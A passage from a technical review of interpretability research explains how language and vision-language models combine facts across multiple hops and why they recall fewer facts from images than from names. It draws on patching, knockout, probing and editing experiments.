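Other experiments show that a model can know two facts without being able to combine them. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), a model trained on invented biographies answered 97 percent of single-fact questions correctly but almost no two-hop questions. Adding combined facts to its training helped with new questions about the people in those examples, but never with questions about anyone else. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed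 to combine two invented facts learned in fine-tuning, but could combine an invented fact with a real one.

Real facts may be easier because they appear in many contexts in the training data and because the model can often retrieve them at more than one depth, as the alternative paths that Hochman and colleagues found suggest. The second lookup is therefore harder in the upper layers, but not always impossible.

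### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines a case where both steps succeed. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". To trace how it does this, the researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, made of 30 million features that are easier to interpret than neurons. They grouped features with related meanings and calculated how strongly each group influenced the others. One path ran from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" to Austin.

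They then tested this path in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. They also suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", so it must have been using the state to find the capital.

However, the substitute model also had a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. Texas is such a prominent attribute of Dallas that the model probably finds it early, which leaves many layers for the second step. Lindsey and colleagues chose this example because their method worked on it, and they estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The example shows that a model can take two steps in one pass, but not that it usually does.

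The order of the steps also becomes less clear in longer chains. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Patchscopes on questions with two to four steps that the models answered correctly. For two-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared at the subject around layer 5 and the answer at the last position around layer 10. For four-step questions, the answer first appeared at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues suggest that the wording of a question can produce a likely answer before the model has worked through the chain. Some long questions may therefore need fewer lookups than they have steps.

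### How often current models manage it

*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with written reasoning turned off, using only facts each model could recall separately. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answered 37 to 64 percent of two-step questions from memory, and at most 12 percent of questions with four or more steps. When the prompt contained the facts, with invented names in place of the real ones, all three answered every two-step question correctly.

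This contrast suggests that the main difficulty is looking up the second fact in the weights, but following a chain can also be hard. When the prompt described a random network of 50 to 60 points, the same models could almost always name a neighbor of a given point, but correctly named a point two steps away only 9 to 40 percent of the time. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that even a very simple two-step question about facts in the prompt was hard for newly trained 8-billion-parameter models. The best model was right about 50 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

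Some of the correct answers from memory may also come from shortcuts. Detkov and colleagues excluded chains with a direct Wikidata link between entities that should be several steps apart, but two entities can appear together in training text without such a link. Yang, Kassner and colleagues use a stricter rule in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, excluding questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

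OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest closed models, can answer some questions with four or five steps without written reasoning, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol fails most of them. Astra runs some of its layers more than once, which may help for the same reason it does in Zhang and colleagues' small models, but OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater general ability.

### Why writing out the first answer helps

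A model that writes down its intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, can split the question into two:

1. "The performer of Imagine is" leads to "John Lennon".
2. "The spouse of John Lennon is" leads to "Yoko Ono".

After the first step, "John Lennon" is part of the input. The name has its own positions, and its vectors start at the bottom of the network, so the early layers can enrich them as they would any other subject's. The model no longer needs a second lookup in its upper layers, and each further step gets its own full forward pass. Writing the name also reduces the competition that Yu and colleagues found. Once "Maria" is in the text as the first answer, the model can go on to predict her husband.

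*Composition Collapse* (2026) found that written reasoning cut failures by a factor of three to five on questions whose facts the model reliably knew. Written reasoning also helped most of the vision-language models that Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues tested in *Too Late to Recall* (2025) with questions about entities in images. These models have to recognize the entity before they can recall a fact about it. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most capability gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning rather than to more reasoning within a single pass.

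Besides taking extra computation, writing out the intermediate answer commits the model to one performer, whereas the vector at "Imagine" can hold several candidates at once. If the model writes "Paul McCartney", the second lookup can work perfectly and still return the wrong spouse.

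## How image and question are combined inside vision-language models

A vision-language model can receive the subject of a question as an image. Given a photo of the Space Needle and the question "Which city is this building located in?", it should answer "Seattle", although the input never names the building. The model has to get the subject from the image and the relation from the words, and combine them at the last position.

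### From an image to visual tokens

LLaVA-1.5, the model in many of the experiments, has three parts:

1. An image encoder divides the image into a grid of 24 by 24 patches and computes a vector for each patch. The encoder is CLIP, a separate network that learned to match images with their captions.
2. A small projection network converts these 576 vectors into visual tokens, which have the same length as the backbone's token vectors.
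3. The backbone, a language model called Vicuna, receives the visual tokens followed by the question's tokens, $[v_1, \dots, v_{576}, t_1, \dots, t_M]$, and predicts the answer as it would continue any text.

Because the image comes before the question, the visual tokens' vectors are the same for any question, just as the vectors at "Beats Music" don't depend on the relation that follows.

Models like LLaVA are often called adapter models, because the projection adapts a pretrained encoder to a pretrained language model. *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Basu, Grayson and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them from cross-attention models such as Flamingo, which have no visual tokens in the input sequence. Instead, extra attention layers inside the backbone attend to the encoder's output. Native models, such as Chameleon and Emu3, learn from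 text and images from the start and can produce both. They convert an image into discrete tokens from a fixed list, much like words. Most of the evidence comes from adapter models.

The text methods rely on a short subject whose last token collects information about the whole name. An image has hundreds of tokens, an object may cover many of them, and none plays the role of that last token. Patches can attend to one another in the encoder, so even a visual token from a corner of the photo may carry information about the building. When Basu and colleagues followed the original causal tracing and added noise to all 576 visual tokens and the words referring to the object, they struggled to restore the answer. Researchers therefore block visual tokens in large groups, swap whole images, or change the words instead of the picture.

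### Blocking the image from the question

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, applied attention knockout to four LLaVA models. They used six types of question from GQA, a dataset about everyday photos. Examples are "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" and "In which part of the image is the dog?" They had about 920 questions per type and analyzed only those that the model answered correctly. They blocked one route at a time in windows of nine layers and measured the relative change in the answer's probability. The results for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, were:

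| Blocked route | Layers with the largest effect | Drop in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Image to question, first drop | 0 to 4 | About 60% on average |
| Image to question, second drop | Around 10 | About 21% on average for four question types, less for the other two |
| Question to last position | Middle layers | Up to about 30% for choosing an attribute |
| Image to last position | None | Slight, and only for questions about location |
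| Last position to itself | None | Negligible |

The image therefore seems to influence the answer mainly through the question's tokens. To find out which visual information accounts for each of the two drops, Zhang and colleagues separated the visual tokens that contain the objects in the question from all the others. Blocking the other tokens caused most of the first drop, and blocking the object tokens caused most of the second. They conclude that the question's tokens first receive general information about the image and then details of the relevant object.

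The evidence is stronger for the second step than for the first. Both drops appear in the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B, but the first is much weaker there. A model based on Llama 3 shows only one drop for the image as a whole, although blocking the two groups of patches separately reveals the same order again. Blocking nearly all visual tokens in the first layers also greatly amplifies whatever the question's tokens can still attend to, so the intervention itself may have caused some of the 60 percent.

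Processing at the question's tokens also resembles subject enrichment. Zhang and colleagues set the MLP outputs there to zero in nine consecutive layers and compared the top tokens in the final layer's vocabulary projection with the original ones. When they started at the first layer, the overlap fell by about 90 percent, compared with about 60 percent when they zeroed attention outputs instead. At the last position, the answer's probability in the projection rose from near zero to between 20 and 70 percent in the middle layers. The answer first appeared in lowercase, and the upper layers then capitalized it.

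Most of these questions are about things visible in the photo, so the model needs no stored facts to answer them. Zhang and colleagues found the same stages on OK-VQA and A-OKVQA, two datasets of questions that require outside knowledge.

### Whether the image has to pass through the question

As in text models, knocking out a route that the model normally uses can cause only a small drop in performance. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, tested for this with activation patching. They ran Qwen3-VL-4B on two images, with the same question but different correct answers. In the first run, they replaced the vectors of the question's tokens in all layers with those from the second run. The visual tokens then supported the answer for the first image, while the question's tokens supported the answer for the second.

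With natural photos, the model's answer followed the visual tokens in 96.7 percent of cases when it had to name an object, but followed the question's tokens in 91.4 percent of cases when it had to give the position of one object relative to another. The last token position therefore usually gets an object's identity directly from the visual tokens, while information about spatial relations reaches it through the question's tokens.

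Blocking the direct route nevertheless did not harm object recognition. Salazar and colleagues attribute this to the model falling back on the question's tokens. When they gave the model an image of random noise but inserted the question's vectors from a run with the real photo, it still named about 82 percent of the objects. The question's tokens thus contain most of what the model needs for this task, even though it normally reads the visual tokens.

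This qualifies the results for LLaVA, because knockout alone can't show that the model normally uses the question route. The question format may also have favored that route, because Salazar and colleagues found that listing the possible answers moved object recognition toward the question's tokens, and three of the six GQA types offer a choice of answers. A model asked which city the Space Needle is in could use either route, or both, because the question requires recognizing the landmark as well as applying a relation. None of these patching experiments included such facts.

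### How concentrated the transfer is in newer models

*Which Computations Drive Visual-to-Text Transfer?* (2026) measures how much of an image's effect has reached the text by each layer. The experimenters take two images, $A$ and $B$, for which the answers to a question are "yes" and "no". They run the model on $A$ up to layer $k$, replace only the visual tokens' vectors with those from $B$, and let the model finish. They then repeat this with the images reversed. Let $m$ be the score of "yes" minus the score of "no", and let $m_k(A|B)$ be its value when the text vectors come from $A$ and the visual ones from $B$. The amount transferred by layer $k$ is

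$$C_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\left[m_k(A|B) - m(B)\right] + \left[m(A) - m_k(B|A)\right]\Big)$$

As an invented example, suppose $m$ is 4 for image $A$ and −2 for image $B$, so the total effect is 6, and both mixed runs give 1. Then $C_k$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(3 + 3) = 3$, so half of the effect has reached the text vectors. The increase in $C_k$ from one layer to the next is that layer's share. Unlike the drops from separate knockouts, these shares add up to the whole effect.

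Very few layers account for most of the effect. Two layers account for 83 percent of it in Qwen3.5-0.8B and 71 percent in Qwen3.5-4B, and layers 8, 10 and 11 account for 72 percent in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Many of Qwen3.5's layers use a form of attention that takes less compute, which may contribute to the concentration, but LLaVA uses full attention in all 32 layers.

The three layers in LLaVA match the second drop that Zhang and colleagues found, when the question's tokens take in details of the object. There is no similar peak in the first layers, where they found the first drop. Because anything the two images have in common cancels out of $C_k$, these early layers may bring over information that the model needs to function normally, but little that decides between "yes" and "no".

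Other models also differ from LLaVA-1.5-13B in the early layers. *FlowMM* (2025) reports that in the shallow layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, image tokens attend mostly to other image tokens and text tokens to other text tokens, and that attention between image and text strengthens in deeper layers. Attention patterns are weaker evidence than interventions, since low attention can still carry important information. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, which also processes sound, *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) found large drops when the question could not attend to the video and audio in the middle layers, but almost no change when the last position could not attend to them.

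Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Language*, examined which words take in the visual information. They showed Qwen2.5-VL 7B and LLaVA-OneVision 7B short videos with one correct and one slightly altered description in Italian. For descriptions of causes, blocking the video from the entire written prompt in all layers lowered Qwen's accuracy by 15.5 points. Blocking it only from the instruction ("Choose the correct description") lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and blocking it from the response did not lower it at all. Most of the useful visual information therefore went into the two descriptions, and nouns were among the words most affected. The pattern was much less clear for the order of events, where both models chose the wrong description more often than the right one even without blocking.

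By about the middle of the network, the first token of an answer no longer depends on the visual tokens. Zhang and colleagues removed them from the last 20 layers of LLaVA-v1.6-13B, which cut running time by about 40 percent without reducing accuracy. Longer answers can depend on the visual tokens in later layers too. In *Which Computations Drive Visual-to-Text Transfer?*, removing them from layer 16 onward lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on mathematics questions by about 18 points, because the tokens it generated while reasoning still drew details from the image. In one example, Qwen3-VL-4B needed two prices from a table of ferry fares and got both wrong without access to the image. Keeping the visual tokens readable but no longer updating them after about the same depth avoided nearly all of the loss.

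### Causal tracing with words swapped

Basu and colleagues adapted causal tracing to questions that require a stored fact. They call words that refer to something in the image, such as "this building", a visual constraint, because the answer has to fit the thing shown. A question can also contain a textual constraint, such as the year in "Name a movie directed by this director in 2006". They marked these constraints in VQA-Constraints, a test set of about 9,700 questions about general knowledge, film directors, countries, famous people and places.

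They corrupt the run by changing the words of the question, rather than adding noise, so that the model no longer needs the image. In the question about the Space Needle's city, they replace "this building" with "Taj Mahal". The probability of "Seattle" falls, although the image stays the same. They then restore the outputs of one or more layers, as in the text version, and measure how far that probability recovers.

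Basu and colleagues found that in LLaVA-7B, MLP layers 1 to 4 at the visual constraint had the largest effect, and restoring a single layer was enough to detect it. For the text version of the same questions in Vicuna-7B, LLaVA's backbone, the effect was in MLP layers 4 to 7 and appeared only when they restored at least five layers together. Questions that also had a textual constraint involved both early and middle layers and required restoring at least six at a time. They conclude that vision-language models retrieve stored information earlier than language models do. This is hard to reconcile with later evidence that vision-language models recognize entities in images only in deeper layers.

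The swap changes what the words refer to but leaves the Space Needle in the image. A simpler explanation could be that restoring an early layer at "this building" only restores the reference to the picture, and later layers then collect the visual details and retrieve the city from them. The early effect would appear under either explanation, so it doesn't show that layers 1 to 4 store the fact.

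Basu and colleagues also calculated how much each visual token contributes to the visual constraint through attention. The contributions were largest in the first attention layer and came mainly from about the last 36 of the 576 visual tokens. The researchers suggest that these tokens summarize the image. However, the tokens correspond to the bottom row and a half of patches in every photo, so their position probably matters more than what they depict. They are the closest visual tokens to the question, and nobody blocked them to test whether the answer depends on them. Information moves from the visual constraint to the last position mostly in layers 16 and 17. This contribution was larger when the answer was correct, but the model's confidence predicted correctness better.

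### Editing what a model answers about an image

MultEdit, the editing method that Basu and colleagues built on these results, changes one early MLP layer. Like ROME, it makes the MLP's second matrix $W$ return a new value $z^*$ for a key $k$, which here comes from the last token of the visual constraint. The new matrix $\hat{W}$ minimizes

$$\|\hat{W}k - z^*\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\hat{W} - W\|^2$$

The first term makes $\hat{W}$ return the new value, and the second keeps it close to the old matrix. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution directly:

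$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(z^* - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{\lambda + k^{\top}k}$$

With $\lambda = 0$, this is the ROME formula without the matrix $C$. A larger $\lambda$ makes the edit weaker but protects other answers.

Basu and colleagues tested the method on about 450 questions that LLaVA had answered incorrectly and on questions about rare landmarks:

| | Wrong answers corrected | Facts about rare landmarks |
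|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer after the edit | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Same, for a reworded question | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Loss of accuracy on unrelated questions | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Before the edit, the corrected answers had a probability of 0.07. Edits in early layers worked better than edits in middle or late ones. This agrees with the tracing results, but as with language models, it is weak evidence that the edited layer stored the original fact. The tests reworded the question without changing the photo, so they don't show whether the edit would carry over to another picture of the same landmark.

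### A single gate in native models

Adapter models have no clear counterpart to the last subject position, but some native models do. In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) identified this counterpart as the special token that marks the end of the image. In Chameleon-7B, preventing the text from attending to this token reduced a captioning score from 0.48 to 0.04, while blocking all other image tokens instead reduced it only to 0.27. In LLaVA-OneVision, an adapter model, blocking the end token had almost no effect, while blocking the others reduced the score from 0.98 to 0.01.

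Patching gave the same result. The experimenters inserted the end token's vector from a photo of one animal into a run with a photo of another. Chameleon's preferred answer switched to the inserted animal in about 90 percent of cases and Emu3's in about 75 percent, while LLaVA's didn't change. The end token, like "Music" in "Beats Music", is the first position at which the whole subject is available, and Chameleon and Emu3 evidently learn to collect information there.

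Emu3 depends less on its end token. For general questions about images, blocking the other image tokens did more damage than blocking the end token. Fine-tuning can also change this dependence. When the end token was hidden during fine-tuning, the model learned to send the information through other image tokens.

### Scene attributes that nobody asked about

An enriched subject vector contains many attributes besides the one asked about. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, tested whether something similar is true of images. They gave three models computer-generated scenes with three to ten objects and asked questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image? Reply in one word." They trained linear probes on the vectors from which the models predict their answers.

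In the best layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, the probes identified the target object's color with 85 percent accuracy, its material with 84 percent and its size with 89 percent. Guessing would give about 12 percent for color and 50 percent for the other two. The probes could read the target's attributes whether or not the question mentioned them, but they were more accurate when it did. For objects in the background, the probes detected which colors, sizes, materials and shapes were present with 65 to 87 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In ordinary photos, they detected a person the question didn't mention 94 percent of the time.

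Much of this information even reaches the output. Fewer than a hundred of the final logits predicted the target's color as accurately as the full vector did. Someone who can see a model's token probabilities could therefore learn things about a user's photo that aren't in the answer.

These vectors differ from an enriched subject in two ways. First, the color of a sphere is in the image, so the model only has to carry it along, whereas it has to add Apple to "Beats Music" from its own weights. Second, the probes read the last position, where the question is available, rather than the subject's position, where it isn't. Unrequested attributes also reach the last position in text, as the misfiring subject heads in Pythia showed. With both text and images, the relation seems to emphasize some information without filtering out the rest. Fedzechkina and colleagues note that the probes don't show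 that the model uses this information.

### How far the parallel with text goes

Subject enrichment has the least direct counterpart in vision-language models. A written name has a position where the early layers can add facts to it. In an adapter model, information about the subject is first spread across many visual tokens, and part of that information moves to words such as "building". In the Space Needle question, "building" comes after "Which city is", so its vector can already depend on the relation. This makes it closer to a subject in a reversed prompt than to "Beats Music" at the start of a sentence.

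Relation propagation is difficult to test in vision-language models. In text, researchers can block the subject and the relation separately. But once the question's tokens have absorbed information from the image, they contain both the relation and the visual subject, so the drop from blocking the question could mean that the last position lost either one or both.

Vision-language models are closest to the three-stage account in the last stage, where attention in the middle or upper layers brings the decisive information to the last position and the answer then becomes visible in the vocabulary projection. But when the question is whether a door is wood or metal, that information describes the picture. This step is attribute extraction in the three-stage account's sense only when the model has to recall something the picture doesn't show.

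The same content can take a different route through the layers when it is given as text instead of an image. Zhang and colleagues replaced the images with detailed captions and gave these to Vicuna-13B, the language model from which LLaVA-1.5-13B was built. In the lower layers, information moved directly from the captions to the last position, which hardly happened with images.

One reason may be that visual tokens enter the backbone in a form that text reaches only after many layers. *LatentLens* (2026) compared visual tokens with the vectors of words in context and found that, on entry, they already resemble text vectors from about layers 8 to 16. The early MLPs that enrich a written name may therefore not respond to visual tokens in the same way.

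## Why models recall fewer facts from an image than from a name

LLaVA-1.5-7B can often name the person in a photo and answer a question about that person when the question includes the name. It frequently gets the question wrong when the question refers only to "the subject of this image". *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) calls a fact unrecallable when the model recognizes the entity but answers correctly only if the question includes the name.

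Recalling a fact about a person in a photo resembles answering a two-hop query. The photo takes the place of "the performer of Imagine", and the person in it is the bridge entity that the prompt never names. The leading explanation, which is also similar, is that the model identifies the person too late for the early layers to add facts about them. The evidence that models recall fewer facts from an image than from a name is much stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

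### How large the gap is

*Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) introduces PopVQA, a dataset built to separate recognition from recall. It pairs 15,395 popular entities with images. About 64 percent are celebrities, and the rest are landmarks, paintings and brand logos. Each entity has at least two questions based on Wikidata, and each question has two versions, such as "Who is the spouse of Robin Williams?" and "Who is the spouse of the subject of this image?" The dataset excludes questions that the image alone could answer, such as a person's eye color.

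Each model first had to name the entity in each image. Cohen and colleagues then compared the two versions of the questions, using only the entities that the model had named correctly:

| Model | Entities recognized | Accuracy from the name | Accuracy from the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 45.3% | 27.6% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with CLIP | 844 | 37.8% | 21.6% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B with SigLIP | 660 | 37.7% | 20.1% |
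| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 65.6% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 47.6% | 43.3% |

The two LLaVA-MORE models differ in their image encoder but have almost the same gap, so a different encoder alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. Accuracy isn't directly comparable between rows because each model recognized different entities.

Images can also contain hints that make the gap look smaller. A French national team uniform, for example, suggests that the person wearing it speaks French. Qwen2-VL was 16.8 points more accurate on questions about paintings when given the image instead of the title, probably because the image helped it guess. For celebrities, it was 12.5 points less accurate with the image. Without the paintings, its overall gap would be about 7 points instead of 4.3.

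When asked for the subject's spouse, parent or child, the model often names the subject instead. This mistake is a clue to why models recall fewer facts from an image, because they make the same mistake in text when they answer a two-hop query with the bridge entity.

Venhoff and colleagues compared 14 vision-language models with their language-only backbones. GPT-4.1 wrote 15,000 questions about images from Wikipedia, and each model answered 1,000 questions about entities it could name. The last two columns show accuracy when the model reasoned in writing before it answered:

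| Model | Type | Name | Image | Name, with reasoning | Image, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | Adapter | 41% | 23% | 46% | 28% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | Adapter | 41% | 24% | 45% | 30% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Adapter | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Adapter | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | Adapter | 68% | 56% | 72% | 71% |
| Pixtral-12B | Adapter | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
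| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Adapter | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Adapter | 49% | 53% | 52% | 56% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | Cross-attention | 36% | 31% | 42% | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Native | 75% | 71% | 79% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Native | 66% | 63% | 70% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | Native | 77% | 73% | 79% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Native | 46% | 46% | 53% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Native | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |

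Without written reasoning, 11 of the 14 models did worse from the image than from the name. The gap was 11 to 18 points in the four LLaVA models but only two or three points in some others, which could be due to chance with 1,000 questions.

For adapter models, this comparison also mixes two possible causes. Training a language model on images changes its weights and may damage some of its knowledge, which would lower its score even if it had no trouble reading the image. (LLaVA-1.5 was compared with Llama 2 chat models, although its backbone is Vicuna, another fine-tuned version of Llama 2.) PopVQA avoids this problem by giving the name and the image to the same model. The LLaVA models show a large gap in both tests, so lost knowledge can't be the whole cause.

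### When the text takes up the subject

Cohen and colleagues used a method they call cross patching to find out when the subject's identity passes from the visual tokens to the text positions. They ran a model on two photos and asked it to name the subject of each. At one layer, they replaced all the visual tokens' vectors in the second run with those from the first. If the model then named the first subject, the decisive information was still in the visual tokens at that layer. If it named the second, the text positions already had that information.

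In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, the answer switched abruptly at layer 20. In LLaVA-MORE, it switched at layer 17 with SigLIP and, more gradually, around layer 24 with CLIP. When the two subjects were of different types, such as LeBron James and the Spotify logo, LLaVA-1.5-7B always named the inserted one if the swap came at layer 14 or earlier. By layer 14, the text positions had already had 13 layers to read the original image. Attention knockout gave a similar result. Blocking the text from the image throughout the second half of the network destroyed recognition, while blocking it only in the last third had little effect.

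The switch shows when the text stops depending on the visual tokens, but those tokens may identify the subject much earlier. To test this, the experimenters froze the visual tokens by copying their vectors from an early layer into every later one up to about layer 20. The text could still use the tokens, but the backbone no longer changed them. Even with vectors frozen from the start, LLaVA-MORE named almost half of its entities with the SigLIP image encoder and over 30 percent with CLIP. LLaVA-1.5-7B needed 4 to 10 more layers of processing to do equally well.

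So for many entities, the encoder and the projection already supply enough information to identify the subject. The gap was larger for these entities, although it should be smaller if slow processing of the visual tokens caused it. In LLaVA-MORE with CLIP, the gap was 18.2 points for entities the model could identify with vectors frozen before layer 5, and 15.4 points for the others. With SigLIP, the gaps were 18.3 and 17 points.

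This is some of the best evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, that the model recognizes the subject too late. A narrower version remains possible, in which the visual tokens identify the subject early but the text positions don't take up this information until the middle layers. Cohen and colleagues also suggest this.

### The missing early site

Venhoff and colleagues looked for the layers that matter for recall in five vision-language models. They used attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching. Activation patching needs a separate run for each component that researchers want to test, while attribution patching estimates the effects of all components at once by using gradients:

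1. The experimenters run the model normally and save the output of every attention and MLP part.
2. They run it again with noise added to the vectors that identify the subject, which are the name's tokens in the backbone and the visual tokens in the vision-language model. They choose the amount of noise so that the model's predictions change by a similar amount in each case.
3. They measure the difference $L$ between the two sets of output probabilities.
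4. They calculate the gradient $G$, which tells them how much $L$ would change if each number in each component's noisy output changed slightly.
5. They multiply the gradient by the difference between the clean and noisy outputs and add up the results.

For a component at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, the score is

$$a_{\ell}(t) = \left|\sum_d G_{\ell}(t,d)\left[H_{\ell}^{\text{clean}}(t,d) - H_{\ell}^{\text{noisy}}(t,d)\right]\right|$$

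where $H$ is the component's output and $d$ runs over the numbers in it. As an invented example, suppose an MLP output has two numbers. Restoring their clean values would change them by 2 and 1, and the gradients are −0.5 and 0.2. The sum is −1 + 0.2 = −0.8, so restoring this output should reduce $L$ by about 0.8, and the component's score is 0.8.

The estimate is reliable only if $L$ changes roughly linearly between the noisy and clean values. Because of the absolute value, a component also gets a high score if restoring it would make the output worse.

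The experimenters averaged the scores over 100 correctly answered questions for each model. In the language models, they found the two sites known from causal tracing, one in the early layers at the subject's name and one in the middle-to-late layers at the last position. When given an image, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had both sites, with the early one at the visual tokens, but the three LLaVA models had only the late one.

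This fits the idea that LLaVA models skip subject enrichment when the subject is an image. But the experiment used only correct answers, so LLaVA can evidently recall some facts without the early site. It may do so in later layers, much as language models could still answer when experimenters forced the subject through a later set of layers. The missing site could still explain why LLaVA recalls fewer facts from images.

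#### What the probes measured

Venhoff and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify what an image shows. In the LLaVA models, accuracy was poor in the early layers and rose sharply from the middle layers onward. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it was high in every layer.

The probes had to distinguish 50 ImageNet object classes, which is a different task from recognizing a particular person or building. A vector can be enough to identify a kind of dog but not Robin Williams. The probes also read the average vector of the question's tokens, so they show when information about the image has reached the question. Poor accuracy in the early layers doesn't mean that the visual tokens lack this information, so the results fit the freezing experiment, in which the visual tokens often identified the subject before the text used it.

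### Patching in what the backbone would have added

If LLaVA fails because its early MLPs don't enrich the subject, supplying their usual output should help. Venhoff and colleagues tested this for each LLaVA model on 100 questions that the backbone answered correctly from the name but the vision-language model answered incorrectly from the image. They ran the backbone on the name, saved the early MLP outputs at the name's tokens, and inserted them into the vision-language model.

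An image has no last subject position, so they had to choose where to insert these outputs. They used gradients to estimate how much patching at each possible starting position would move the model toward the backbone's answer, then patched at the one with the highest estimate. On average, this corrected 35 percent of the answers, compared with 16 percent for random positions.

The result shows that LLaVA's later layers can use facts from the backbone's MLPs when those facts reach them. It is weaker evidence that late recognition causes the poorer recall from images. The MLP outputs for "Perito Moreno Glacier" may already contain "Argentina", so the patch could supply the answer itself and improve recall regardless of the original problem.

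The comparison with random positions is also biased toward the heuristic. The backbone's answer was correct for all these questions, so the experimenters used information about the right answer to choose the position. They also picked the best range of layers after seeing the results. But complete recovery was unlikely, because image training has changed LLaVA's weights and there may be no position where it normally receives such a vector. Missing enrichment could therefore still be the main cause, even though 65 percent of the answers remained wrong.

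Back-patching tests more directly whether the delay matters. This method runs vectors from late layers through earlier layers again, and it corrected the answers to many two-hop queries in text. When the experimenters applied it to the visual tokens, it corrected only 13 percent of the answers, slightly fewer than the random patches did.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, got similar results with Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. They tested five tasks and chose the best layers for each combination of model and task. Back-patching closed about a third of the gap between text and images on average, with the largest gain, 17.8 points, in Pixtral's judgments of whether a scene was happy or sad. For factual recall, it did much less:

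| Model | Accuracy from the name | Accuracy from the image | Gain from back-patching | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 73.5% | 68.1% | 0.3 points | 6% |
| Pixtral-12B | 83.4% | 45.0% | 2.4 points | 6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 80.7% | 66.5% | 1.8 points | 13% |

As a control, the experimenters applied back-patching to the text versions, which should benefit only from the extra computation. For factual recall in Qwen2-VL and Gemma-3, the control did better than back-patching the image for more than half of the layer pairs.

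These weak results are evidence against a simple delay at the visual tokens, but they are consistent with a delay in moving the subject to the text. If hundreds of visual tokens each hold part of the information about a face, running them through the early layers again may not produce a single vector that the MLPs process like a name. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that the model may need more processing at the question's tokens to identify the subject.

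Gemma-3-12B has a gap of about 14 points in Nikankin and colleagues' results but none in the benchmark that Venhoff and colleagues built. Some of the 14 points probably come from failures to recognize the subject, because Nikankin and colleagues didn't use a recognition filter to limit their questions to entities that the model could name.

### Different components for images and names

For each task, Nikankin and colleagues also identified one circuit for the text version and another for the image version. A circuit here is a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons that, by their measure, accounts for at least 80 percent of the model's performance. They divided each circuit by position into three parts: the text or image that supplies the data, the question, and the last position.

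To compare circuits, they calculated the overlap, $O$, as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either one. Since large circuits overlap by chance, they corrected this with the overlap $O_r$ of random circuits of the same size:

$$\frac{O - O_r}{1 - O_r}$$

For example, if two circuits overlap by 30 percent and random ones by 10 percent, the corrected overlap is 22 percent. Across the five tasks, the corrected overlap averaged close to zero at the data positions, 12 percent at the question and 38 percent at the last position.

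The experimenters then swapped components between the text and image circuits. Swapping those at the question or last position reduced performance only slightly, so different components seem to do similar work there. But swapping those at the data positions reduced performance to the level of random components.

In a factual query, subject enrichment would take place at the data positions. The experiment therefore supports the view that images and names differ mainly at this stage, while relation propagation and attribute extraction work similarly for both. It doesn't show that the image components work too late.

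Venhoff and colleagues found that Gemma-3-12B has the same early site for names and images, but they compared whole attention and MLP parts, layer by layer. Nikankin and colleagues compared individual heads and neurons in the same model and found little overlap. Gemma may therefore process names and images in the same layers but with different neurons.

### Whether early visual tokens are foreign to the backbone

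The explanation also assumes that visual tokens enter the backbone in a form its early layers can't use. Venhoff and colleagues compared LLaVA's visual tokens with the starting vectors of words and found average cosine similarities of 0.06 to 0.08, where 0 means the vectors are at right angles.

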